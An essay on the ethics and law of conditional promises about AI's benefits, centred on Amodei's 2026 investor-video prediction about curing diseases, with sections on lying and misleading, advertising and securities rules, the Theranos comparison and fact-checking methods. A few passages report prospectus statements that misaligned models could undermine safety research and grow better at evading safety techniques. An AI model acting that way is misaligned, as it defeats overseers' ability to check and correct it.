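Stating a condition somewhere may not be enough if listeners often miss it or notice only that the speaker sounds careful. Philosophers disagree about how much a speaker owes to people who draw false conclusions from her words. Regulators have had to settle a narrower version of that question because advertisers often print the qualification to a promise in much smaller type than the promise itself.

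### Lying and misleading

In September 2026 Amodei said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI, a remark that CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) put in its headline. Philosophers use the word "lie" more strictly. Jennifer Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) defines lying as saying something you believe to be false while vouching for its truth, with exceptions for metaphors, irony and slips of the tongue. Misleading is causing a false belief without saying anything you think is false. On this definition, a company that merely kept quiet about a danger did not lie, though it may have misled the public.

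Saul doubts that the distinction between lying and misleading usually matters morally. In one of her examples, a man wants to kill a guest who has a severe peanut allergy, so he cooks her dinner in peanut oil. When she asks, he truthfully says that he didn't put any peanuts in. He deserves no credit for avoiding a lie. Saul allows exceptions, such as in a courtroom, where someone else has the job of asking follow-up questions.

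The unconditional claim about AI is unusual because the misleading part is what the speaker actually says, whereas the cook can protest that he never said the food was safe. In the invented example, where the overall probability of a cure was 0.42, a speaker who says "AI will cure disease" thinks the sentence slightly more likely to be false than true. Whether she is lying on Saul's definition depends on whether such mild doubt counts as believing the sentence false. The philosopher Thomas Carson offers a broader definition that can also cover saying something one merely doesn't believe. If the probability is 0.22, calling the claim a lie is easier to justify. A speaker who is confident both that AI will be safe and that it will bring the cures is saying what she thinks.

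Like other claims, a conditional claim can mislead even when the speaker believes it. Suppose a fundraiser thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that anyone will build AI safely, and tells donors, "If we build it safely, AI will cure disease." She believes this, but her donors will probably infer that she expects to succeed. She owes them some idea of how likely she thinks the condition is to be met, as well as the condition itself.

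### The condition held in reserve

In *Insinuation, Common Ground, and the Conversational Record* (2018), Elisabeth Camp explains how people avoid responsibility for what they communicate. When a gangster admires a shop and says it would be a pity if anything happened to it, the shopkeeper knows this is a threat. But the gangster's words also have an innocent meaning if one assumes he is just a worrier. Camp points out that his denial can work without being believable, because he can still refuse to let the threat onto the record of what he has committed himself to.

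An AI advocate who says "obviously I was assuming that we build it safely" is, like the gangster, appealing to a background assumption. Her reply is much more plausible than his if she published that assumption years ago. Unfortunately, having published it would help a calculating speaker as much as an honest one.

The essay may clear her of lying but not of misleading people. One way to judge this is to ask what she would do if she met someone acting on the unconditional claim. TechSpot repeats a story from Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, that AI researchers are taking up smoking because they are so confident that AI will cure cancer. The story may well be exaggerated, but most speakers who met such a smoker would mention the conditions at once. Someone who would correct him in person has the same reason to state the conditions to a large audience, which may include other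 people like him.

### Predictions and promises

A weather forecaster who wrongly says it will rain is at fault only if she had poor evidence or overstated it. A builder who says the roof will be finished by Friday has taken on the job of finishing it by then. If he then stops working, he is at fault even if he had good evidence on Monday that he would finish.

"AI will cure disease" is mostly a prediction, because no AI company controls clinical trials or the biology of cancer. But a developer partly controls whether its AI is safe, so when it adds "if AI is built safely", it is describing its own work. A passenger who says "I will be there at six if the train runs" has no duty to make the train run. But if the engineer who maintains the brakes says it, he is partly committing to do that work, and he can't use the "if" as an excuse for neglecting it.

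Under the prevention doctrine in contract law, a person who causes a condition to fail generally cannot use that failure to escape the contract. A buyer who agrees to purchase a house if a bank lends her the money, but never applies for a loan, may still have to pay. By the same reasoning, a developer that cut corners on safety could not excuse the missing cures by saying that nobody had built AI safely.

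Anthropic has formally accepted a duty of this kind. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its prospectus, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. The company must balance this purpose against its shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this balance, so other members of the public, including cancer patients and people who fear that AI will kill them, cannot.

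Anthropic also has incomplete control over the outcome. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. He adds that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement as its core plan and says it would lose to rivals without it. Nolan reports that Anthropic also expects it might become less able to measure how well its models are aligned as they get better at evading some safety techniques. An honest version of "if we do this right" would therefore separate what the company commits to doing from what it needs its competitors and governments to do.

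People can acquire duties by raising expectations, even if they promise nothing. Thomas Scanlon (1998) argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* that someone who leads another person to expect something of him, and can see that she will suffer a significant loss if he doesn't do it, must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. Often a timely warning is enough. For example, voters might be willing to accept weaker safety rules because a developer has led them to expect safe AI and cures. If the developer then finds that its safety research is failing, it should tell them before they give up the rules, without waiting to be asked.

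### Being effective and being honest

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the temptation to leave out qualifications in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. He said scientists are bound to tell the whole truth, with all the caveats, but are also human beings who want to prevent a disaster. To do that they need public support, and therefore media coverage, which he said means offering "scary scenarios" and saying little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind". Each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, he said, adding, "I hope that means being both." The *Detroit News* then quoted the passage in an editorial without its last sentence, which made him sound like an advocate of exaggeration.

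Schneider later suggested using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and backing up short statements with longer articles and books. Amodei backs up his short statements more thoroughly than any other head of an AI company, which helps people who read the longer texts.

The conflict between honesty and effectiveness is milder than Schneider feared if, as most experiments suggest, speakers lose little trust by admitting uncertainty. It hardly arises for a condition as short as "if AI is safe", but it is real when a promise depends on eight or ten conditions, since no television interviewer will let a guest recite them all. The speaker then has to choose, and the fairest choice is the condition that would most change what her listeners are about to do. Voters considering a safety law most need to hear about safety, while a patient thinking of postponing surgery because she expects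 AI to cure her soon needs to hear how long trials take.

Exaggeration can also stop working. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that some of the loudest people warning about AI in 2023 and 2024 had used sensational language and called for extreme actions without enough evidence, and that a backlash was inevitable. He said both risks and benefits deserve careful discussion. The doctors who mocked his investor video ten months later were arguably part of a similar backlash, this time against a promise.

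In *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John challenges the idea that openness is always a virtue. He argues that many non-experts wrongly believe that good scientists follow simple rules and keep their values out of their work. When these people see how scientists really behave, as they did after climate researchers' emails leaked in 2009, they may stop trusting findings that deserve their trust. John also questions sincerity, arguing that a scientist who speaks as an expert should assert what meets the shared standards of her field, even if her private convictions are stronger or weaker than those standards support.

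One reply is that scientists could correct the false picture instead of protecting people from the truth. Another is that secrets come out. The emails did so much damage partly because the public had not expected them, and people who discover that experts have been managing their beliefs have good reason to trust those experts less. A company with shares to sell also shouldn't be trusted to decide what the public can handle.

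John's argument does little to justify dropping the condition from a claim about AI. It concerns the untidy process by which scientists reach their conclusions, whereas "only if the AI is safe" is part of the conclusion. His point about sincerity even counts against the boldest claims, because a company head can sincerely believe that Alzheimer's will be gone within ten years without that belief meeting medical researchers' standards for knowledge.

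### Duties that vary with the speaker

A speaker owes her audience more if she controls whether a claim's condition holds, or if she knows far more than they do. She also owes more when she asks more of them, because someone who hands over their savings relies on a claim more heavily than someone who hears it on the radio and forgets it.

| Speaker | Position | What to add to "AI will cure disease" |
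|---|---|---|
| Developer | Partly controls safety, knows most about the systems and sells them | The safety condition, what the company will do to meet it and which results would make it stop |
| Investor | Profits when others believe the claim | The size of his stake, and whether he has evidence beyond the developer's word |
| Official | Helps to make the rules on which safety and access depend | What the government must do, and who bears the cost if it fails |
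| Campaigner | Controls little but asks people to give time, money or votes | The condition the campaign wants to bring about, and how likely success is |
| Scientist | Has listeners who may take a personal forecast for a research finding | Which part is established and which part is her own guess |

These duties also apply to warnings. A campaigner who says that AI will kill everyone should state the assumptions behind that claim, just as someone who promises that AI will cure diseases should.

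Many of the best-known speakers have several roles. Andreessen invests in AI companies and advises the US president, and Hassabis is both a scientist and the head of a developer. They can reasonably accept the strictest duty attached to any of their roles, because listeners cannot tell which role they are speaking in. Burgum's unconditional promise is harder to excuse than the same words from a blogger, because he belongs to a government that can affect whether the necessary conditions hold.

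Developers might object that strict duties put honest companies at a disadvantage, because a company that states the conditions on its claims will lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. That is a good argument for applying the same rule to everybody, which is roughly what advertising law does.

### Advertising rules

In the United States, the FTC treats an advertisement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It judges the advertisement by its net impression, meaning what people take from the whole advertisement, so one can be deceptive even if every sentence in it is true. In its 1983 policy statement on deception, the agency warns that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable readers may glance only at the headline.

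Under the FTC's 2013 guidance on online advertising, companies should place a disclosure as close as possible to the claim it qualifies. A disclosure can limit a claim but can't correct a false one. If a necessary disclosure won't fit, the company should drop the claim. The FTC can treat an opinion as a factual claim, even if it begins with "I think", when consumers would reasonably take it as one. Advertisers also need a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it.

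Under the British advertising code, qualifications "may clarify but must not contradict" the claims they qualify. For example, a shop that advertises itself as open every day can add "from nine to five" but not "except Sundays".

It is unclear how that rule would treat "AI will cure disease" followed in small print by "if AI is built safely". Logically, the condition narrows the claim without contradicting it, but its effect on a reader depends on how likely the condition is to hold. In the invented example, when safe AI was likely, a reader who missed the small print would be only a little too hopeful, because the probability of a cure was 0.42 instead of 0.5. When safe AI was unlikely, the probability fell to 0.22, less than half of what the headline implied, which makes the small print much closer to "except Sundays".

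American rules on prescription drug advertising are stricter still. Advertisements must strike a "fair balance" between benefits and side effects, and the FDA considers how prominently and in how much detail the advertiser presents each. Television advertisements must include a "major statement" of the main risks. A 2023 FDA rule requires this statement to use plain language, to be as easy to follow by ear as the rest of the advertisement, and to have matching text on the screen, without distracting sounds or images.

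Drug advertisements on television could leave out the full list of risks if they told viewers where to find it. In September 2025 the FDA called this a loophole, announced that it would write a new rule to close it, and said it was sending thousands of warning letters to drug companies. Its complaint closely resembles the objection to claiming that AI will bring benefits while stating the condition only in a separate essay. Drug companies may not promote an experimental drug as safe or effective before it is approved.

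These rules cover product advertisements, not a politician's speech or an essay about the future, and the US Constitution would prevent the government from applying most of them to either. They are still a useful model because regulators have spent decades working out how to keep an attractive claim and its qualification together.

### Rules for selling shares

Securities law comes closer to the AI case, because investors are paying for results that don't exist yet. American courts have long ignored puffery, praise so vague or so obviously exaggerated that no reasonable investor would rely on it. For example, "We have a great team" is puffery, but a reasonable investor could rely on "We will open 40 shops by June" because it is a specific commitment.

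Courts also developed the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which investors cannot complain that a forecast alone misled them if the document surrounded it with specific warnings. In a leading 1993 case, buyers of bonds in Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino sued because the prospectus had said the casino should earn enough to pay its debts. They lost because the prospectus had also warned in detail about competition in Atlantic City and the casino's lack of an operating history.

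The court required warnings to be substantive and tailored to the particular forecast. A general remark that investments are risky doesn't count. Nor can a company describe a danger as merely possible when it has already occurred. In another case, a judge compared a company that does this to a hiker who warns a companion that there might be a ditch ahead when he is nearly certain that the Grand Canyon is one foot away.

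In 1995 Congress added a statutory safe harbour for forward-looking statements, which are statements about a company's plans or the future. It protects a company that labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings, or if investors cannot prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. Executives who make a forecast aloud can use the safe harbour by saying that results may differ and naming an accessible document that contains the warnings. Lawmakers therefore accepted that a speaker can put a condition in another document, provided the speaker tells the audience where to find it.

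The safe harbour excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Anthropic's registration statement describes its sale as an initial public offering, so the statute would not protect a forecast in the November video. It might protect the same forecast if Amodei repeats it to shareholders next year. In both cases he could still argue that the warnings bespoke caution, because that doctrine comes from the courts and does not exclude initial public offerings.

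Buyers in a public offering can also sue over a misleading prospectus or sales talk without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, a recorded roadshow is a kind of prospectus. It may add to the registration statement but must not conflict with it, much as a qualification in a British advertisement may clarify a claim but not contradict it. Only information that reaches investors before they commit their money counts, so a company can't correct a misleading pitch with a careful letter afterward.

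The main authority on statements of opinion is the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare*, which concerned a company's stated belief that its contracts were legal. The court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that would surprise a reasonable investor, such as that no lawyer had looked at the contracts. It added that judges must read such statements in context, including any hedges and disclaimers.

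### Recent cases about AI

Regulators and investors have brought several cases over exaggerated claims about AI.

| Date | Who acted | Claim | Finding or allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | SEC | Presto Automation said that its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Staff had to help with most orders |
| January 2025 | Investors, in a New York federal court | GigaCloud, an online furniture marketplace, described its use of AI in the documents for its public offering | The judge let the investors' claim go ahead |
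| April 2025 | FTC | Workado said that its detector of AI-written text was 98 per cent accurate | A test on general text found 53 per cent |
| April 2025 | SEC and federal prosecutors | Albert Saniger told investors that his shopping app, Nate, used AI to complete purchases | They allege that contract workers in the Philippines did it by hand |
| April 2025 | National Advertising Division, an industry body | Apple advertised a set of AI features as "available now" | Some had not been released, and the footnotes were neither clear enough nor close enough to the claim |

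The Apple case comes closest to a claim with a missing condition. Apple had disclosed the truth, but it made the mistake of doing so in footnotes. Apple disagreed with the finding but agreed to follow the recommendations.

All five cases concern what a product did at the time. The boldest claims about AI are the hardest to police because they concern the future. A regulator can test a detector or count the orders that people handled, but it can't test a cure that somebody expects in 2036.

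### Applying both standards to the investor video

Nothing in the public record suggests that Amodei lied when he told investors that four kinds of illness would be relics of the past. He has expressed much the same belief in his essays for two years. But his wording is stronger than his other statements support. He sees at least a 10 per cent chance that AI will destroy humanity, so he can hardly be certain that it will end Alzheimer's. He did say "I think", but that seems to apply mainly to the date.

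Amodei was speaking as a developer who wanted money, so the strictest duties apply. "If we do this right" partly meets them because it presents the outcome as somebody's responsibility, but it leaves out what doing it right involves and what Anthropic would do if it found that it couldn't. He could have used about ten seconds of the 42-minute video to say, "If we and our competitors keep these systems under control, and if trials become much faster, these diseases could be relics within ten years."

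Advertising and drug rules don't directly govern a pitch for shares, but they suggest what to look for in one. The table lists considerations on each side.

| Standard | In the video's favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Net impression | Anthropic placed "if managed well" above the video, and Amodei states a condition near the prediction | The condition is vague and is not in the same sentence |
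| UK rule on qualifications | "If we do this right" can clarify the prediction | It is unclear whether it covers the four illnesses at all |
| Fair balance | The video has a chapter on safety research | The published excerpts contain no equally concrete danger beside the cures |
| Puffery | "An age of miracles" is too vague to rely on | The prediction names four kinds of illness and a deadline |
| Bespeaks caution | The prospectus has about 90 pages of risk factors | Warnings must fit the forecast, and a warning about extinction says nothing about the length of drug trials |
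| Statutory safe harbour | None | It excludes initial public offerings |
| Opinion rule | Amodei says "I think", and his essays explain his reasoning | Investors may want to know how he allowed for the time that trials take |

A court would also ask whether the prediction mattered to a reasonable investor. Anthropic's website for the sale reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over a year. Someone who bought shares because of those figures may not have cared about the Alzheimer's prediction. But the company presumably included it because it expected investors to like it. Rami Elghandour, a biotechnology executive quoted by TechSpot, thought that using such a claim in a pitch reeked "of desperation".

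Anthropic had expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. According to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), it sold 980 million at $83, for a total of $81.3 billion, and the price rose by 17 per cent on 19 November, the first day of trading. Investors wanted the shares, but these figures don't show what difference the video made.

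Direct Message News shares Chakravorti's concern that the warnings are meant only for shareholders. Investors can sue if a prospectus misleads them. A voter who opposes a safety law because of the same video has no such claim, although her mistake could matter more than theirs, and for now she is protected only by the speaker's own sense of what he owes her.

### The comparison with Theranos

Several critics compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos claimed to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Her case was already getting public attention. Lewis (2026) reports in *Elizabeth Holmes* that a documentary about her, co-directed by the comedian Nathan Fielder, had taken more than $90 million since its release on 16 October, less than four weeks before Anthropic published its video.

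A jury convicted Holmes in January 2022 of defrauding investors, and a judge later sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison. She had told investors that her machines could already do things they could not, while Theranos ran many of its tests on other manufacturers' equipment. She had also shown them reports to which she had added drug companies' logos. The SEC alleged that Theranos had claimed it would take in more than $100 million in 2014, when the true figure was little more than $100,000.

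In a post that Marcus collected, the journalist Charlotte Alter asked how Amodei's claim that AI "can" cure cancer differed from Holmes's claim that Theranos "can" test blood, since both seemed to mean that it might one day be possible. Holmes made a similar point in her defence, testifying that she had wanted to tell investors what the company could do years in the future. But the jury convicted her after hearing evidence that she had misdescribed what the company was doing at the time.

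The comparison with Theranos fails here. Amodei said that the illnesses "will be" relics, which is plainly a prediction and not a claim about what AI can do today. Investors who doubted him could consult any oncologist, whereas Theranos's investors could not see inside its machines. Theranos also gave patients unreliable test results that they might have acted on, but no patient has received a treatment because of the video. Anthropic's main products exist and earn money.

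Alter's question is still a good reason to avoid the word "can". "AI can cure cancer" may mean that it is able to now or that it might eventually, and a listener who hears the first meaning will be badly wrong. Burgum's milder remark has the same ambiguity.

The claims in Anthropic's pitch that most resemble Holmes's in kind are the modest ones about the present, such as the founders' remark about faster clinical trial reports, which Constantin quotes. That remark describes what a product does now, so a customer or regulator could check it. Nothing suggests it is false, but a false claim of that type would be much closer to the Theranos case than any forecast about 2036.

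Alheli Picazo, another critic in Marcus's collection, argued that each fantastical prediction strengthens the case against trusting company heads or their products. This objection holds even if nobody has committed fraud. Outsiders can't yet verify the prediction, so they have to judge the person making it, and each broken promise would make his next claim less credible, including any claim that his systems are safe.

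The safety condition may be harder to check than a blood test. In *Theranos whistleblower says AI lab NDAs are ‘likely illegal’* (Constantin, 2026), Tyler Shultz, who helped to expose Theranos when he worked there, says he thinks AI is easy to fake and hard to vet, and that investors must do their own investigating. He also thinks the non-disclosure agreements AI companies ask people to sign may be illegal. Employees were the first to learn that Theranos's machines did not work, and employees of an AI company would probably be the first to learn that it was not meeting the safety condition.

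## How journalists, fact-checkers and critics can keep the conditions in view

A fact-checker cannot rate the prediction that Alzheimer's will be gone by 2036, because the evidence does not exist yet. Philosophers have argued since Aristotle about whether statements about the future are already true or false, but the answer makes no difference to a reporter, who cannot check the prediction now in either case.

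### Fact-checkers' rules on predictions

Several fact-checking organisations refuse to rate predictions. PesaCheck, which works in 18 African countries, lists statements about the future among the things it cannot check. FactCheckNI, in Northern Ireland, says it could check a claim that cross-border trade doubled in the last two years, but not a claim that trade will double in the next two. Kyra Haas, who interviewed the heads of the three best-known American fact-checking teams after the 2018 midterm elections, concluded, "Opinions don't work. Neither do predictions" (Haas, in *RJI Student Innovation Fellow finds fact checking trickier than anticipated*).

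Other organisations apply a broader test. In *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, PolitiFact asks whether a statement is "rooted in a fact that is verifiable", and in *How We Work*, AAP FactCheck asks for "clearly verifiable elements". According to Check Your Fact's *Our Methodology*, its writers also avoid ambiguous wording, so they would have trouble with "relics of the past" even in 2036. FactCheck.org has no explicit rule on predictions in *Our Process*, but it expects whoever makes a claim to supply the evidence, and a reporter can ask for that evidence on the day somebody makes a forecast.

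Fact-checkers are not always as strict as their rules. In *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, Nieminen and Sankari (2021) examined a random sample of 858 PolitiFact articles and found that 92 of them, or 11 per cent, rated claims that nobody could check in practice. These included vague claims as well as predictions.

The political scientists Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, objected to fact-checkers calling predictions accurate or inaccurate. They argued that this treats facts as unambiguous when people can reasonably dispute them. Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that they had overgeneralised, partly by including outlets that do not check facts regularly, and presented a study in which fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, answered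 that shared political bias could also explain the agreement, and that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future.

Amazeen's evidence is a good defence of fact-checking in general, but it doesn't justify rating predictions, and on that narrower point Uscinski and Butler are right. Ten fact-checkers could all agree that cancer will still exist in 2036 and all be wrong.

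PolitiFact's treatment of a promise by Barack Obama shows the danger and a way around it. In 2008 it rated as true his statement that people who liked their health plan could keep it. Five years later, after insurers had cancelled millions of policies, it named the same promise its Lie of the Year. In between, Obama said he had told people they could keep a plan "if it hasn't changed since the law passed". PolitiFact could check this claim because it was about the past. It found at least 37 times when he or a senior official had made the promise, and none when he had stated that condition.

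PolitiFact caught this retreat from an unconditional claim to a conditional one without predicting anything. Journalists covering AI can do the same by checking what a speaker said and when, whether a condition was there from the start, and whether the present-day facts offered as evidence are correct. They can also check other people's accounts of what the speaker said. NIK's post on X was a claim about Amodei's words, so a fact-checker could have checked it that evening, even though nobody could rate the forecast inside it.

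### A procedure, applied to the ten-year claim

A reporter who hears a large claim about AI's benefits can go through seven steps.

1. Quote the claim with the sentences on either side of it.
2. Restore any condition that the speaker has attached to it, there or elsewhere.
3. List the conditions that the speaker left out.
4. Ask what evidence there is that each condition will hold.
5. Compare what the speaker has told other audiences.
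6. Check whether anyone is drawing a policy conclusion that needs the unconditional version.
7. Write down the date and what would count as failure.

The claim to test is Amodei's prediction, in Anthropic's investor video of 10 November 2026, that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Nearby in the video he said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", but published accounts differ on what came directly after the prediction. A reporter can settle this by watching the public video, and should print the timestamp so that readers can check. Nieminen and Sankari's criteria for a good fact-check include taking account of surrounding words that would change how people interpret the claim.

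Another of their criteria is that fact-checkers should split up statements that contain several claims. PolitiFact gave such a statement a single rating in a third of the articles they sampled. Amodei's sentence contains four predictions. If the one about heart disease came true but the one about Alzheimer's failed, a single verdict in 2036 could hide the success.

At least three conditions are on record: "if we do this right" in the video, "if managed well" in the prospectus, and the arrival of powerful AI in the 2024 essay. A few outlets each restored one of them. EconoTimes put the essay's condition in the line under its headline. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, 2026) put the video's condition in its second sentence, as "if AI technology is properly applied". The translation specifies what "this" refers to, which Amodei had left open. A reporter who restores a condition should also say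 where it comes from, because a condition in an old essay is not something Amodei told investors.

The passage leaves out most of the conditions that medicine imposes, from recruiting patients for trials to making treatments affordable. No news story has room for them all, so the reporter must choose those most likely to make the prediction fail. There is a strong case for including safety, the length of trials and access. Access matters because a disease is not a relic while people who cannot afford the cure still die of it. An OpenAI employee made a related point, Constantin reported, when Amodei wrote in August that curing cancer would win the public over. She replied that the drug industry constantly produces advances but is still among the least trusted, and that people will judge AI companies on pricing and access too.

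The evidence on safety is mixed at best. According to Nolan, Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned models could undermine that work. If so, the people responsible for meeting the safety condition depend partly on the systems whose safety is in question.

There is better evidence that AI can help with discovery. Mion (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* that Anthropic's model Claude found a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. The Korean journalist Park Jung-min (박정민, 2026) adds that Anthropic has bought several biotechnology start-ups and opened a laboratory in San Francisco. But Shrivastav quotes Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* as calling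 such forecasts "complete BS". Leiden said Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI firms, which analysed 10,000 compounds, and that none had independently produced a viable drug. That record is striking, but it describes past systems, and "independently" is a demanding standard for a tool that chemists use.

Both sides' evidence is mostly about finding drugs. The ten-year deadline depends at least as much on testing them, and none of Anthropic's laboratories or acquisitions shows that trials will get shorter.

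Amodei's verb changed from one audience to another. In an earlier interview on *60 Minutes*, according to ifeng, he said that AI could help find cures for most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's and even double the human lifespan. In September 2026 he wrote that AI "could" cure "most major diseases". In November he told investors that four kinds of illness "will be" relics, without the "most". A reporter should print these versions together and ask him which one he stands by, since a change of wording doesn't prove bad faith. The comparison can be short, as in Park's news item, which sets the investor video beside Amodei's August remark that most people find the cancer promise deceptive and leaves readers to compare them.

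NIK's call to "ACCELERATE" depends on either the unconditional claim or a separate argument that moving faster does not make AI less safe. A story that quotes only the prediction would let readers assume that Amodei agrees with NIK, even though Amodei had called for a slowdown in September.

That leaves the record for 2036. The deadline is 10 November of that year, but "relic" could mean several things.

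| Reading of "relic" | What it would require by November 2036 | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | The illness has almost vanished, as smallpox has | Few doctors would expect this even of excellent treatments |
| Amodei's 2024 figure for cancer | Cases and deaths both down by 95 per cent or more | His essay has no such figure for mental illness |
| Lenient | Regulators have approved treatments that prevent or cure most cases | Many patients might still be unable to get them |

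On the middle reading, cancer deaths would fall from almost 10 million a year to about 500,000. The reporter should ask Amodei which reading he means and record his answer. If he doesn't answer, the 95 per cent figure is the fairest choice for cancer because it is his own.

Signs that the forecast is failing could appear well before its ten years are up. Treatments usually spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline. Unless that time shrinks, treatments meant to reach patients by November 2036 must enter the pipeline between late 2028 and late 2029. If no plausible cure for Alzheimer's is in human trials at the start of 2030, and trials are as slow as ever, the forecast will be in serious doubt almost seven years before its deadline.

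The record of a claim should also include its condition. If governments halted advanced AI in 2029 after an accident, Amodei could fairly call his conditional claim untested only if the condition was already on record.

News organisations already keep records like this for politicians. PolitiFact tracks presidents' campaign promises, and PesaCheck's parent organisation has a tool called PromiseTracker. The people who keep these records only have to return to each promise later, not decide whether it is true on the day it is made.

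In the meantime, a fact-checker can publish a verdict that admits the limits of what can be checked. PesaCheck's labels include "Not Eligible", which suits the forecast itself, and "Missing Context", which suits NIK's version of it. EUfactcheck, a European project, rated a claim about Apple's cuts in greenhouse gas emissions "uncheckable". A commentary from the American think tank AEI argues that fact-checkers gain credibility by admitting when nobody can test a claim. That seems right, provided that they also explain what the claim depends on, such as how long a drug trial takes.

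### Writing a better headline

None of the headlines on the November claim discussed earlier included its condition. Other headlines from the same week, and one from September, also left out conditions.

| Report | Wording of the headline | Difference from what Amodei said or wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Mion, September | "AI could cure most major diseases within next decade" | Very little; it matches his September essay, without "carefully wielded" |
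| ifeng | Major diseases "may become history within 10 years" (translated) | "Will" becomes "may" |
| Park | "Cancer and Alzheimer's will be relics of the past within 10 years" (translated) | "I think" disappears from inside the quotation marks |
| Shrivastav | "AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?" | The prediction becomes a question, and mental illness disappears |
| Constantin, on the page | "AI will end cancer within a decade" | One illness stands for four, and "I think" disappears |
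| Constantin, for sharing | "Can AI cure cancer?" followed by "relics of the past" | "Will" becomes "can" |

Constantin's article appears twice because websites often give a story one headline for its own page and another for links on social media. A third line, the summary that search engines use, has "could cure cancer". One accurate article therefore reached readers with "will", "can" or "could", depending on where they saw it. Writers usually take care over the page headline, but far more people may see the other two.

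Softening the verb to "may" or "could" is a poor fix because it hides how bold Amodei's claim was and still leaves out the condition. Adding a question mark has the same weakness.

Moving his "if" into the headline is better, but it creates a problem of its own. "Cancer will be a relic within a decade 'if we do this right'" joins words that he may not have joined, and the condition is too vague to help anyone. The safer course is to report the prediction as his and state the conditions in the reporter's own voice:

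*Anthropic chief predicts end of cancer by 2036, which would take safe AI and faster drug trials*

This keeps his confidence intact. It is also fair to him, because he has argued in his essays that the benefits depend on avoiding catastrophe and that regulators must reform how they test drugs. The conditions are in the same sentence as the promise, where the experiments on press releases suggest they are most likely to be kept. An editor short of space could cut everything after "2036", so the first sentence of the story should repeat the conditions. That sentence should also mention that he was selling shares.

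### A consistency check

Reporters can sometimes test a speaker's confidence against another number that the speaker has given. Amodei's estimate of the risk that AI destroys humanity, which Nolan reports in *Fortune* as 10 to 25 per cent, limits his confidence in the cures to 75 to 90 per cent if the catastrophe would come first. More generally,

P(cures) ≤ 1 − P(catastrophe before the cures)

The ceiling rises if some of the risk comes later.

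| Share of the risk that comes before the cures | Ceiling if the risk is 10% | Ceiling if the risk is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 75% |
| Half | 95% | 87.5% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

These figures are upper limits, because they assume that medicine is certain to succeed if people survive. Suppose that by "will" he means he is 70 per cent sure, and that all the risk comes before the cures. Then his confidence in the cures, given survival, must be 0.70/0.90, or about 78 per cent, at the lower estimate of the risk, and 0.70/0.75, or about 93 per cent, at the higher. If he means 80 per cent, it must be about 89 per cent at the lower estimate and 107 per cent at the higher, which is impossible. Since he predicted the end of four kinds of illness together, he must be at least as sure of ending each one, including Alzheimer's, as he is of ending all four.

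The check shows that Amodei cannot mean the prediction unconditionally and with near certainty while also believing that most of a 10 to 25 per cent risk comes first. It does not show that he contradicted himself, because someone who is 70 per cent sure of something may well say that it will happen. It also does not show whether the cures are likely or whether his estimate of the risk is sound.

The figure also needs checking. It seems to come from a 2023 interview with the podcaster Logan Bartlett, in which Amodei gave a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something would go catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. He included misuse of AI and conflict between countries. A disaster of that size might set medicine back by decades without killing everybody, so "destroys humanity" is stronger than his wording. The estimate is also three years old, and he has since written that developers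 and governments can change the odds. A reporter should ask him for a current estimate and the period it covers before basing a story on the old one.

The check works equally well on pessimists. Someone who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone by 2035 cannot be more than 10 per cent sure that it will cause mass unemployment in 2045.

### Existing tools and audits

In *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* (2022), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan analysed more than 50 news articles and listed the ways such articles tend to mislead. Coverage of promises about disease is open to several of these pitfalls, such as treating company spokespeople as neutral experts, repeating phrases from publicity material, and mentioning a system's limitations only late in the article.

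They also warn against presenting limitations as the opinion of sceptics. Much of the coverage in November did this. Shrivastav's headline includes "Big Tech's Promise Meets Pharma Scepticism", and Constantin's includes "Doctors push back". Both articles are sound, but this framing presents the length of a drug trial as one side's position in a dispute. Readers who think drug companies are greedy or doctors are conservative may then discount it. Writers can avoid this by stating the fact first and adding the critics' views afterwards.

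One item on the list, unjustified claims about future progress, has aged. Some forecasts that many reporters would have put under that heading in 2022 have since come true, for instance in mathematics, so boldness alone is a bad reason to dismiss a prediction. The list also has no entry for conditional claims repeated without their conditions, so a reporter would have to add one.

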